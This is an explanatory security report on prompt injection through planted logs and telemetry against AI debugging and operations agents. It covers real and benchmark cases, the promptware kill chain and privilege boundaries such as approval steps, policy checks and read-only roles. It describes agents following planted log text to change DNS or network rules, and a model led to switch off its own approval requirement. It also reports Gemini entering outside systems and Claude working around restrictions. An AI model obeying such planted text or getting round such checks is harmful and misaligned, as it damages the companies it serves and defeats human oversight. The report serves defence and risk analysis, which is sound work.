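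|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Anyone who could reach a public service | A request log entry | The engineer's | No; a mock engineer lost a login to a phishing link | Product flaw, since fixed |
| AIOpsLab trials | Any visitor to the website | Logs and traces | The agent's own | No; the agent proposed a harmful fix to the same application | Controlled attack |
| LogJack | Any user whose input causes an error (assumed) | Cloud logs and error reports | None; the test software intercepted the commands | No | Benchmark |
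| Sentry | Anyone who copied the public key | An error report, or Seer's analysis of it | The developer's | Yes, to the developer's machine | Controlled attack |
| Cloudflare | Anyone whose request the firewall blocked | The firewall log | The company's Cloudflare account | Yes, to the DNS settings | Controlled attack |
| Datadog | Anyone who copied the public token | A false alert | The engineer's | Yes, to the engineer's machine | Controlled attack |
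| Security triage (Pandey and Bhujang) | Anyone whose text enters the log | Invented security logs | None; the model had no tools | No; wrong verdicts and summaries | Benchmark |
| Forensics (Nakajima) | An intruder already on a Windows machine | A scheduled task's settings | The forensics tool's | Yes, to a Linux machine | Controlled attack |
| Azure SRE Agent, April flaw | Nobody had to write anything | Its usual data, while outsiders could watch | The agent's own | No; a test stream showed live credentials | Product flaw, since fixed |

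The August flaw in Azure SRE Agent is missing because Microsoft hasn't said which systems an attacker could reach.

Four attacks moved into a different system. In Nakajima's, the attacker already controlled one machine. The other three started with no access to the victim, and all three come from Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks. Other researchers have tested only parts of the same route.

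The cases marked "no" stopped for different reasons. LogJack and the triage tests couldn't have shown lateral movement because no command ran. The AIOpsLab trials measured each attack by the fix the agent proposed, so they ended before an attacker could have tried to enter another system. Only the Gemini case gives evidence that a product's limits held an attacker back, and that evidence is weak because Tenable didn't report trying to go further.

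All four movements went through a coding agent or another agent that somebody had connected to outside tools. None went through a commercial operations agent such as AWS DevOps Agent. The vendors may have restricted those products better, or researchers may not have published tests of them.

### Why one model scored 0% and 90%

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word in LogJack. Tenet says its Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten on the same model.

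| | LogJack | Tenet's Cloudflare attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 32 fixed texts, the same for every model | One disguise, a security scanner's finding, which Tenet may have refined |
| Task | Investigate and fix production problems | Review requests that the firewall blocked |
| Tools | A test program that accepted AWS and shell commands but ran none | Claude Code, connected to Cloudflare |
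| What counted as success | The first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly | Apparently, a hijacked domain |
| Trials | 160, five for each text | Not published |

Scoring accounts for only part of the gap. Even if every dangerous command Sonnet issued in Shah's trials had served the attacker, the rate would have been 19.4%.

The choice of text probably matters more. LogJack's figure is an average over 32 texts. If one text succeeded 90% of the time and the other 31 always failed, the average would still be below 3%. None of Shah's texts got Sonnet to copy a command, but a real attacker could keep writing new ones, as Tenet's attacking agent did.

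LogJack's texts may also have been easier to recognise because Shah pointed the commands at placeholder web addresses reserved for examples, which a real attacker wouldn't use. The placeholders may have helped Sonnet flag so many of the attacks, although Shah didn't test this.

The tools and the task can also change a model's behaviour. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested data theft from groups of cooperating agents, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model consistently identified the attack as suspicious when it had to send private data out through a notification agent, and resisted much better than when the attack had to copy the data into a public database. This is possibly because sending private data to somebody looks more like theft than writing it to a database. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6 may treat a log entry that recommends broad new permissions as suspicious, but a DNS correction as the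 normal response to a scanner's finding.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which changing the software around the models reversed their ranking. The researchers measured ordinary performance, but resistance to attack may be just as sensitive to that software.

A high attack success rate is more informative to a buyer than a low one, because a successful attack proves that a particular set-up can fail, while failures show only that the tested texts didn't work under the tested conditions. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. LogJack is good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 is a better choice than Llama 3.3 70B for an agent with a command line, because both models read the same logs and had the same tools.

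Neither 0% nor 90% predicts how often an attack would succeed at the buyer's company. Suppose the lamp shop's agent had permission to change DNS records but came across the planted entry in only one investigation in ten. At Tenet's 90% rate, the attack would then have a 9% chance of succeeding per investigation, which could still be enough for an attacker who keeps sending requests.

A buyer would learn more from a test of its own configuration in which the testers can revise their text after each refusal. The buyer should also ask how many different texts the testers tried, since a thousand trials of one text may reveal little about how another would perform.

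### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a list of the stages an attacker goes through, to find places to interrupt it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for attacks that work through a model's input. The paper calls hostile text, images or audio "promptware" because they behave like malware, using the permissions of the application that reads them.

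The table applies their seven stages to the lamp shop.

| Stage | Meaning | At the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the material a model is reading | The agent's query returns the planted log entries |
| Privilege escalation | The text persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse | Unnecessary, because the agent's job includes editing network rules |
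| Reconnaissance | The text leads the model to find out what it can reach | The text could ask the agent to list the shop's network rules |
| Persistence | The text survives to affect later sessions | The entries stay in the log until the shop deletes them |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems | The agent relaxes a rule in the payments account |
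| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The attacker copies customer records through the exposed page |

Privilege escalation usually means gaining more access to a system. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, where the "privilege" gained is that the model will do what its training or instructions forbid. They accept that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would carry out the requested action anyway. Debugging agents are especially exposed to attacks that skip it, because their job is to make repairs.

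Reconnaissance also comes later than in a conventional attack. An intruder normally studies a target before breaking in, but here the attacker can use the planted text to make the model explore the target after the text arrives. An attacker who already knows the application can skip this stage.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. Text in a stored document or email has no effect until a search retrieves it, while text in an agent's long-term memory affects every later session. A planted log entry is normally the first kind, but it would become the second if the agent saved the false diagnosis as a lesson for future outages.

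Command and control requires persistence and a model that can fetch material from the internet. Only two of the attacks in the paper achieved it through prompts alone. Several others used a prompt to install ordinary malware, which then handled the communication.

A short attack chain can be as harmful as a long one. Tenet's Cloudflare attack needed no reconnaissance or command channel, yet it ended with control of a company's domain settings.

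### What the paper's numbers count

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. Their breakdown adds up to 22, with seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches only the more recent attacks.

The figure of eight attacks with lateral movement covers only the 21 incidents from 2025 and January 2026, some of which had only two or three stages. Over the whole period, 11 of the 36 incidents involved lateral movement, and each of the 11 had at least four stages.

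Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 after 2024. Researchers and attackers have thus demonstrated more elaborate attacks, but the counts don't measure how common such attacks are, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples.

Their definition of lateral movement is also broad. It includes attacks that pass from one agent to another inside the same application and attacks that spread between users. In the Morris II demonstration, for example, a hostile email led email assistants to copy its text into their outgoing messages. Another of the 11 is much closer to the lamp shop case. In it, untrusted content led the coding agent Devin to expose a service to the internet.

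By this definition, Tenet was right to call the step from Seer to the coding agent lateral movement, since one model's output carried the attack into another. The Azure flaws fall outside the kill chain because no prompt triggered them.

None of the 36 attacks entered through a log or other telemetry. Most used web pages, emails, documents or code repositories. The closest case is an attack on Salesforce's agents through a web form for sales enquiries, which strangers are supposed to fill in. Timing doesn't fully explain the absence of log attacks, because Tenable and Pasquini et al. had both published attacks through logs in 2025.

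### How OWASP and MITRE divide the same attack

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list sorts attacks by type of risk, and none of its ten headings names lateral movement.

Under OWASP's headings, the Cloudflare attack combines agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. The attacks through Sentry and Datadog also involve unexpected code execution. Tenable's phishing link fits human-agent trust exploitation, where a person relies too much on what an agent tells them.

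These headings help a company check that it has considered each risk. But if the lamp shop rated the risks one at a time, it might judge each moderate and overlook the route from a visitor's request to the payments account. "Goal hijack" is also an awkward label for a false diagnosis, because an agent that accepts the diagnosis is still trying to fix the outage, as the engineer asked.

MITRE's ATT&CK does include lateral movement, and two of its techniques resemble the attacks in these cases. One is the misuse of tools that manage software on many machines, which describes Nakajima's attack well. The other is tainting shared content, where an intruder puts something harmful in shared storage and waits for another user to open it. A false Sentry report works similarly, but ATT&CK's intruder already has access to the storage, whereas anyone can use a public key to write to Sentry.

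The Cloudflare attack fits ATT&CK less well because the attacker never entered a remote system. Instead, the agent made a permitted change through the normal interface.

MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, has entries for indirect prompt injection and for misuse of an agent's tools. An analyst could use these alongside the ATT&CK entries that cover what happened to the company's systems. MITRE's list of software weaknesses includes the confused deputy, but its entries describe faults in a product, whereas the Cloudflare attack depended on how the customer had combined two connectors that each worked as intended.

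None of these schemes deals well with Seer, which turned a stranger's claim into what looked like Sentry's own finding. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions manipulated telemetry only in passing, but it describes a similar problem called authority collapse, in which an agent condensing its memories keeps a claim but drops the limits on how far to trust its source. Researchers observed this in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Seer lost the same information while writing an analysis rather than condensing its memory.

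### Who is responsible

Microsoft was clearly responsible for the faulty access checks in Azure SRE Agent. Responsibility for attacks that use planted text is harder to assign, because model makers, monitoring services and customers can each prevent part of the attack.

One argument for holding model makers responsible is that agents fail to separate data from instructions, which Tenet Security calls "a limitation of the models themselves". LogJack supports this argument because it found that some developers' models did much better than others on identical logs.

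A model maker can reply that the model cannot determine which changes a company wants. A request to redirect the lamp shop's domain might come from an attacker or from an engineer moving the website to a new host. This reply is weaker when the model maker also supplies the coding agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because the company then chooses the agent's default settings, including whether it requires approval before running an unfamiliar command.

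Sentry's best argument, which the software company Pinggy also makes, is still that a filter for planted repairs would remove genuine reports too. That argument applies to what Sentry accepts, but Tenet also objected to what Sentry passes on. Tenet's researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that Sentry's connector returns strangers' text to agents "as trusted system output". Sentry knows which reports arrived with a public key, but the agent can't take that into account unless the connector includes that information.

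Customers decide what their agents can do, which is the strongest reason to hold them responsible. Neither Anthropic nor Sentry decides, for example, whether the lamp shop's agent can also reach the payments account. Jeff Brown, in IANS, advises customers to treat systems with public keys as open to anyone and to limit what an agent may do with what it reads there.

The best argument on the customers' side is that thousands of companies would each have to discover a danger that Sentry could flag for all of them with one change to its connector. A small company may have nobody who knows to look for it. The website Tech Jacks Solutions objects that Sentry's refusal moves the entire burden to individual development teams at the same time.

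These arguments are compatible. Sentry can label text by its source, a coding agent's maker can set cautious defaults, and the customer can decide which capabilities to combine. None of them can do the others' part, and customers have the most to lose while they wait for the other two to act.

### Whether criminals have used planted telemetry

As of early December 2026, no published report confirms that a criminal has planted telemetry to move laterally through a debugging agent. The closest documented cases are Tenet's tests in June, when its package reportedly ran on machines at outside companies.

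CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether anyone has used the Sentry technique maliciously. Tech Jacks Solutions refers to "active exploitation" up to 21 June 2026, but Tenet had published its own test results on 9 June, so the phrase may refer to those tests. None of the other coverage names a criminal or a victim.

Shah cites a related incident in which an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the code-editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt told the AI to delete stored data, shut down machines and remove user accounts. The attacker was trying to use an agent's cloud access against its owner, but the prompt arrived in tampered software instead of a log.

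Criminals have also attacked MCP servers directly. Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) describes an active malware campaign that enters Linux systems through MCP servers and other services exposed to the internet, then steals credentials and moves laterally. The researcher German Fernandez first documented the campaign's tools in June 2026. The attackers don't need to mislead a model because they enter through the exposed server itself.

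The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because planted telemetry would be hard to identify afterwards. SC Media reports that security software on a company's machines treats an agent's actions as authorised. An investigator might find that an engineer's account changed a DNS record and blame a mistake or a stolen password. To find the real cause, the investigator would need to know what the agent read just before the change, and the company may have deleted that log entry by then.

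Agents' own records are often little help in working out what happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which the best of three early methods for tracing failures in teams of agents found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Another study replayed existing agent records, which rarely showed whether anyone had approved an action and never showed when it happened.

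It is also possible that few criminals have tried. An attack through telemetry works only if an agent reads the right entry, treats it as true and has permissions the attacker can use. An exposed server or a stolen password is a more predictable way in. That could change as more companies give debugging agents permission to make repairs.

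## Which privilege boundaries stop the movement

A company can let a debugging agent make repairs and still use privilege boundaries to limit the harm a planted log entry can cause. Privilege boundaries are limits on what the agent can read or do, enforced by something other than the model. For example, a cloud provider may refuse a request because the agent's account lacks permission. One way to judge a boundary is to compare the systems an outsider could reach with and without it.

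### A small access graph

Suppose the lamp shop has a public enquiry form, a log store, a debugging agent, a developer's shell (the command line on a developer's machine), a cloud role that manages the shop's servers, and a DNS account. Six links connect them.

| Link | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| Form to log store | The shop logs any enquiry it can't process |
| Log store to agent | The agent reads recent errors |
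| Agent to developer shell | The agent can run commands there |
| Developer shell to cloud role | The machine holds a saved key for the role |
| Agent to DNS account | A connector lets the agent edit DNS records |
| Cloud role to DNS account | The role can read the DNS password from the shop's store of secrets |

The next table assumes the worst at every link, so the agent follows whatever it reads and nobody intervenes. An attacker who can only fill in the form could then reach these systems:

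| Link removed | What the attacker can still reach |
|---|---|
| None | Log store, agent, developer shell, cloud role, DNS account |
| Form to log store | Nothing |
| Log store to agent | Log store |
| Agent to developer shell | Log store, agent, DNS account |
| Developer shell to cloud role | Log store, agent, developer shell, DNS account |
| Agent to DNS account | Log store, agent, developer shell, cloud role, DNS account |
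| Cloud role to DNS account | Log store, agent, developer shell, cloud role, DNS account |
| Both links to the DNS account | Log store, agent, developer shell, cloud role |

The attacker can reach the DNS account either through the agent's DNS connector or through the developer's shell and the cloud role, which has access to the DNS password. Removing only the connector, the obvious response to Tenet's attack on Cloudflare, therefore doesn't stop the attacker here, and neither does removing only the cloud role's access to the password.

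The graph can also mislead if people leave out a link. For example, someone who controls the shop's DNS may be able to receive its password-reset emails and use one to get into the cloud account. If so, taking away the agent's shell would no longer keep the attacker out of the shop's servers.

### Why a resistant model is not a boundary

A model that usually ignores planted text makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove any link from the graph. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

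| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

The lowest rate is the one Anthropic reported for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, made a similar calculation about ordinary mistakes, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would get through 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. (The exact figure is nearly 37%.)

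Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always reacts the same way to the same text, sending 20 copies achieves no more than sending one. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure, or rehearses on a private copy of the agent, could do better than the formula predicts. The company also can't know the rate for text that nobody has written yet.

If an agent has no permission to access the DNS account, every attempt will fail unless the system that checks permissions has a flaw. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who conclude that "the model is never the control". Instructions to the model are not a control either. In LogJack, Llama 3.3 70B still ran planted commands after Shah had told it only to report.

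### What the agent may read

A planted log entry can't influence an agent that can't read the log. Customers can limit what AWS DevOps Agent reads by service, resource, tag or region. AWS warns that the agent's map of an application doesn't show everything it can access, so a reviewer has to check the permissions directly. AWS also warns that an agent with too little access may miss causes in supporting systems such as networks and databases.

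These limits apply to whole sources of data, but a single log entry can contain both the server's error code and a visitor's sentence. If the shop withholds the log to block the sentence, it also withholds the error code. Telemetry sanitisation can remove the sentence and keep the error code, but it has to cover every field that visitors can write to.

Some jobs also need the risky records. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an AWS agent that reads firewall logs, network records and recent configuration changes to find out why a firewall blocked legitimate traffic, which it could hardly do without the firewall logs.

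AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that all connected data sources contain trusted data. That may be possible for an internal payroll system, but a shop with a public website can't guarantee it, because strangers cause many of its log entries.

Keeping secrets out of telemetry matters because a leaked password can give an agent access that doesn't appear in any list of its permissions. If a program prints its database password when it crashes, anyone who can read the log can use the password, including an agent with a shell. AWS's agent doesn't filter personal information from its summaries, and AWS recommends that customers redact it before storing logs. In October 2026, AWS also warned that its audit log records unrecognised fields in requests to the agent exactly as sent, so customers shouldn't put passwords in those fields.

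Clean logs don't protect secrets stored elsewhere. An agent that can run commands on the developer's machine can use the key saved there, whatever the logs contain.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act with the permissions of the person using it or with its own account. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an AWS design that takes the first approach. Sales and finance staff use the same agent, which passes each employee's identity to the databases behind it. The databases then block sales employees from finance records, even if planted text has caused the agent to request them.

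Limiting the agent to the permissions of the person who asks for help works well for employees with narrow permissions. An engineer who repairs a lamp shop's servers has broad permissions, and text planted in the logs can lead the agent to misuse any of them. The limit also doesn't suit an agent that starts from an alert at night, because nobody has made a request and there are no user permissions to apply.

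An agent with its own account can have narrower permissions than any engineer. In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* points out that the agent then doesn't have to borrow an employee's permissions.

The separate account helps only if the agent can't also use the engineer's keys. In an AWS guide to reading DevOps Agent's investigations from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, the connection uses the credentials on the engineer's workstation. AWS says the connector doesn't increase anyone's permissions, which is true of the engineer, but a stranger whose text misleads Kiro gains the use of the engineer's permissions.

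AWS also advertises "confused-deputy protection" for DevOps Agent's role. AWS says conditions on the role let only agents set up in the customer's own account use it. This should stop another AWS customer from using the service to get into the lamp shop's account. It doesn't protect against a stranger's text in the shop's logs, because the shop's own agent reads that text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the broader point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

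### Separate identities for reading and changing

An agent only needs to read for most of an investigation, though it may need to change something at the end. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes a Kiro setup with a read-only role for normal use and a more powerful role for when it's needed. It treats the permissions as the only security boundary and the agent's instructions as a way to reduce mistakes.

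While the agent has only the read-only role, planted text can't make it change anything in the cloud account. But if the agent can switch roles from its own shell, it could follow a planted instruction to do so, which means it effectively has the permissions of both roles.

The agent keeps its false diagnosis when it switches roles, even if a person controls the switch. Suppose the shop's agent reads the planted entry under the read-only role, concludes that a DNS record is wrong, and asks for the powerful role to correct it. If the engineer grants the role, the agent can make the harmful change, but the separation gives the engineer a chance to question the diagnosis first.

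### Outbound network access

If the developer's shell can contact only approved addresses, the agent can't download a program from an unknown site or send the cloud key to one. But as in the Cloudflare attack, it can still misuse an interface the company has to allow, which here is the cloud provider's. In the graph, the attacker may be unable to send the cloud key out but can still have the agent use it through that interface.

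Package registries are a harder case. AWS's *Document history* describes an optional sandbox where DevOps Agent can write and run code. For each of two common package managers, the customer chooses a registry run by AWS, its own registry, or none, and the sandbox automatically allows traffic to the chosen registry. Tenet's package in the June attack on Sentry came from the public npm registry. A similar package could reach the sandbox without breaking the network rules if the chosen registry carried everything on npm, but not if it carried only packages the customer had reviewed.

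Each investigation gets its own sandbox, a small virtual machine, and AWS also restricts calls from it to read-only operations. A hostile package in the sandbox could read what the agent can read and might try to send that data out, but it couldn't use those calls to delete a server.

### Approval of changes

An approval step has to be out of the model's control, which it wasn't in one AWS package.

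On 3 August 2026, AWS disclosed CVE-2026-18733, a flaw in ready-made tools for Strands Agents, its open-source kit for building agents. One tool runs operating system commands and asks the operator to approve each one, but it also had a setting that let the model skip approval. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), planted text could lead the model to turn on that setting and run a command the operator had not approved.

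Version 0.8.0 of the package fixes the flaw. AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately not to give the tool to an agent that reads untrusted content, which would rule it out for most debugging agents. It also advised them to isolate any agent that used the tool and give it as few permissions as possible.

An approval can also cover more than the person intended. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which one approval led to several executions when an agent retried a task or resumed after a crash. Each execution had a new single-use token, so checking the tokens didn't prevent the repeats. The remedy was to count how many times the agent had used each approval and keep the count outside the model's prompt.

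Suppose the approval step works perfectly, and the lamp shop's agent asks to point the shop's domain at a new address, saying that a scanner found the old one out of date. The engineer can see what would change but not whether the new address belongs to the shop. If asked why the change is needed, the agent will repeat the explanation the attacker planted in the logs. To catch the attack, the engineer has to check a source the attacker couldn't write to, such as the shop's own list of servers.

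A clear request makes that check easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a generic request to "continue" hides the decision. It recommends a structured proposal, carried out under an expiring identity with narrow permissions. An engineer may well refuse a proposal that includes an unfamiliar software source. A proposal to return a service to an earlier version is harder to judge, because engineers also do that after real faults.

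Approval can still reduce the risk a lot. If the model proposes a harmful change in 5% of attempts and engineers catch nine out of ten of them, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds falls from 64% to about 10%. This assumes engineers are as likely to catch the proposals that fooled the model as any others, which is optimistic for text designed to look routine. But an engineer who catches one attempt can warn colleagues and block the source.

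In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says that requiring approval for every action in production makes agents nearly useless during incidents. Assaraf recommends letting agents run read-only queries within an approved scope and requiring approval for changes that are irreversible or could affect many systems. Coding agents are also moving away from constant approval. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made Claude Code's auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

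### Policy checks on each tool call

A policy check is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each request against written rules and blocks any that break them. The AWS and SANS specialists consider it the most important pattern for securing agents, provided it refuses anything the rules don't allow.

AWS announced a service of this kind, Greenlight, in December 2026 and offers it as a preview. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and records, and people approve them. Greenlight uses mathematical logic to look for conflicts between rules and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. It enforces the rules outside the agent's own software, so the model can't turn off the check as it could in CVE-2026-18733.

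Whether a rule stops the attacker depends largely on how precisely it limits what the agent can do. A rule that lets the lamp shop's agent edit DNS records, with no limit on their values, would allow the attacker's change. A rule that DNS records may point only to addresses the shop owns would block it, even if the planted text had fooled both the model and the engineer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default.

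The stricter rule also adds work when the shop moves to a new host, because somebody has to update the list of addresses before the agent can help with the move.

Greenlight's proofs apply only to the rules and systems that the company described, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. They don't show that the company chose the right rules. If the shop forgot that its cloud role can read the DNS password, a proof based on the shop's description could miss that route.

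The checkpoint also works only if the agent's requests pass through it. AWS says policies in its AgentCore service apply to all tool traffic routed through its gateway. If the agent can use the developer's shell directly, it could make the same change there without the request passing through the gateway.

Some actions look acceptable one at a time but are harmful in sequence. AWS has added rules that consider the sequence of an agent's actions, according to an AWS article that HKU SPACE reposted as *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. The shop could use such a rule to forbid DNS changes once the agent has read visitors' text in the same session. That would block the attack on the DNS connector, but it would also block many genuine repairs that began with an error in the log.

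*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes a stronger claim for external checks. Its design treats the model as a possible attacker and checks the model's code before running it. According to the paper, any harmful injection must either send private data somewhere unauthorised or trigger an ability the agent was never given. This omits injections that use a false diagnosis to make the agent misuse an ability it does have. If the shop lets its agent edit network rules, the agent has permission to open the wrong one. An external check can prevent this only if somebody has specified which rules must stay closed.

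### AWS DevOps Agent as a real design

AWS DevOps Agent combines many of these boundaries, and its history shows how quickly they can change. Customers organise it into Agent Spaces, which AWS calls the primary security boundary. Each space defines which accounts and outside services its agent can use. Originally, the agent's tools could open tickets and support cases but couldn't change any other resources.

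On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes an operator requests. They are off by default. To turn them on, a customer registers a second role, separate from the one the agent uses for reading, and enables the feature.

AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the standard policy for the second role, allows every action on every resource except in nine services, most of which manage identities, accounts and credentials. It doesn't exclude AWS's DNS service.

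The role sets the maximum permissions the agent can have, but the agent normally gets fewer, according to Takayama (2026), *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a hands-on test that quotes AWS's documentation. The operator approves each change, and the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation and those resources. The operation must also be on AWS's list of supported actions. Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources, change the limits on its own permissions, or pass a role to another service, which could indirectly give it more access.

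Takayama tried two repairs. The first was to open an inbound network rule to reconnect a database, the same type of change that exposed the lamp shop's payments system. The agent refused because the action wasn't on AWS's list of allowed actions. The second repair added a network route, and it worked after Takayama clicked Approve. Both faults were real but created for a demonstration, so the test shows how the limits work but not how an operator would respond to a planted diagnosis.

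The narrow credentials are a strong boundary because AWS's permission system enforces them whatever the model has read. But the agent service has to put together the right credentials for each operation. If a flaw there let an attacker obtain broader ones, only the role's own policy would limit them, and the standard policy would allow almost anything. The 2026 flaws in Azure SRE Agent are a reason to take that possibility seriously. Customers can reduce the risk by writing a narrower policy for the role that allows only the repairs they want the agent to make.

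AWS also lets customers connect their own MCP servers, but warns that these may lack the controls on its built-in tools and recommends limiting them to read-only actions. If the lamp shop connected an MCP server with write access to its DNS settings, it could recreate the dangerous link in the graph.

In November, AWS documented more actions that the product, now called AWS Ops Agent, can take in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. In December, AWS added connections between Agent Spaces, with guidance on connecting production and non-production spaces. A customer who reviewed a space in July would need to review it again after enabling these features, because the list of reachable systems may be out of date.

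### Whether read-only agents are safe

An agent with only read-only tools can't change a system by itself. It doesn't follow that planted text can't lead to a change.

AWS describes a pipeline in which DevOps Agent investigates a fault and writes a repair plan. The plan becomes the prompt for Kiro, which runs unattended with permission to write files and use a shell. Kiro edits the code and opens a change request, which a developer reviews before the company deploys the change.

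The developer's review protects the live system, but it happens after Kiro has run. If planted text misled the first agent, its false diagnosis would reach a second agent that can run commands. The possible damage depends on what Kiro's build environment can access, such as code repositories, stored keys and outside networks. AWS doesn't report testing the pipeline with planted text, so this route remains hypothetical.

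In the graph, a read-only agent has no link to the developer's shell or the DNS account, so the attacker can't get past the agent. The link to the shell returns if the agent's report is passed to a coding agent in that shell, or if a developer copies a command from the report into it. The attacker can then reach the cloud role and the DNS account.

Read access can also give someone the means to make changes, as the credentials in Azure SRE Agent's activity stream could have. In August 2026, AWS extended the permissions that a customer may give DevOps Agent for investigations, including permission to decrypt data. Decryption alone doesn't change anything, but it can make an encrypted password readable.

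The label "read-only" is therefore a poor guide to an agent's reach, even though it fairly describes the agent's tools. A company also needs to know which secrets the agent can see, who or what receives its answers, and what that recipient can do.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two popular rules of thumb warn against combining certain abilities in one agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

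A debugging agent can easily have all three abilities. The lamp shop's agent reads error reports that contain both customers' details and text written by strangers, and it can send data out through the developer's shell. Blocking outbound traffic would remove the third ability if the agent had no other way to send data out.

The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't fully cover attacks that change a system. Tenet's Cloudflare attack redirected a domain without needing to steal data. *ASTELD* (2026), drawing on Microsoft's analysis of the personal agent OpenClaw, widens the third ability to include acting on outside services. It argues that when all three abilities are present, prompt injection becomes a way to bypass authorisation rather than a content-filtering problem.

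Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

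| Property in Meta's rule | The lamp shop's agent | How the shop could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Processes untrustworthy inputs | It reads text from the public form | Give it only error codes and counts |
| Accesses sensitive systems or private data | It can reach the cloud role and customer records | Run it on a test system with invented data |
| Changes state or communicates externally | It can run commands and edit DNS records | Give it read-only tools and no outbound access |

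The second option is usually impractical because the agent has to investigate the live system. The shop must then choose between an agent that can read everything but change nothing and one that can make repairs but never sees text from strangers. If it needs one agent to do both, Meta's rule requires supervision, which brings back the problem of people approving fixes that look routine.

The rule applies to a single session, but a false diagnosis can outlast that session. The shop might run a read-only session that writes a repair plan, then a second session that carries it out without reading any logs. Each session appears to follow the rule, but the plan brings the stranger's claim into the second one. The shop would have to treat the plan as untrustworthy input too. An agent's saved memories can create the same problem.

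A diagram reproduced by Conffab labels any two of the properties "safe", which is too strong because an agent that reads hostile text and can restart servers might cause an outage without access to private data. Meta itself promises only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

### Movement without an attacker

An agent can also enter other organisations' systems when nobody has planted anything. Google's Gemini entered three real systems during a cybersecurity test after a configuration error gave it internet access. Assaraf points out that it recognised the error and stopped only after it had crossed the boundary. Assaraf lists the missing controls as network isolation, a list of permitted targets, limited credentials, and an independent check before each action. None of these controls depends on the model correctly judging whether it is in a test.

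In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers less dramatic cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

These weren't attacks through telemetry, and most of the models weren't debugging anything. But a debugging agent often meets restrictions too, and it may have access to more credentials. Suppose the lamp shop's agent is trying to fix a real outage and the cloud provider refuses its request to restart a server. If an old log entry contains an administrator's password, the agent might use it. It would then have entered a system that the shop's engineers had deliberately closed to it, even though nobody had planted text in the logs.

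Removing the password from the log would prevent this, as would a network rule that blocked the agent from the administrator's login page. Telling the agent to respect restrictions might work most of the time, but Assaraf advises companies to assume that an agent that can cross a boundary might eventually do so.
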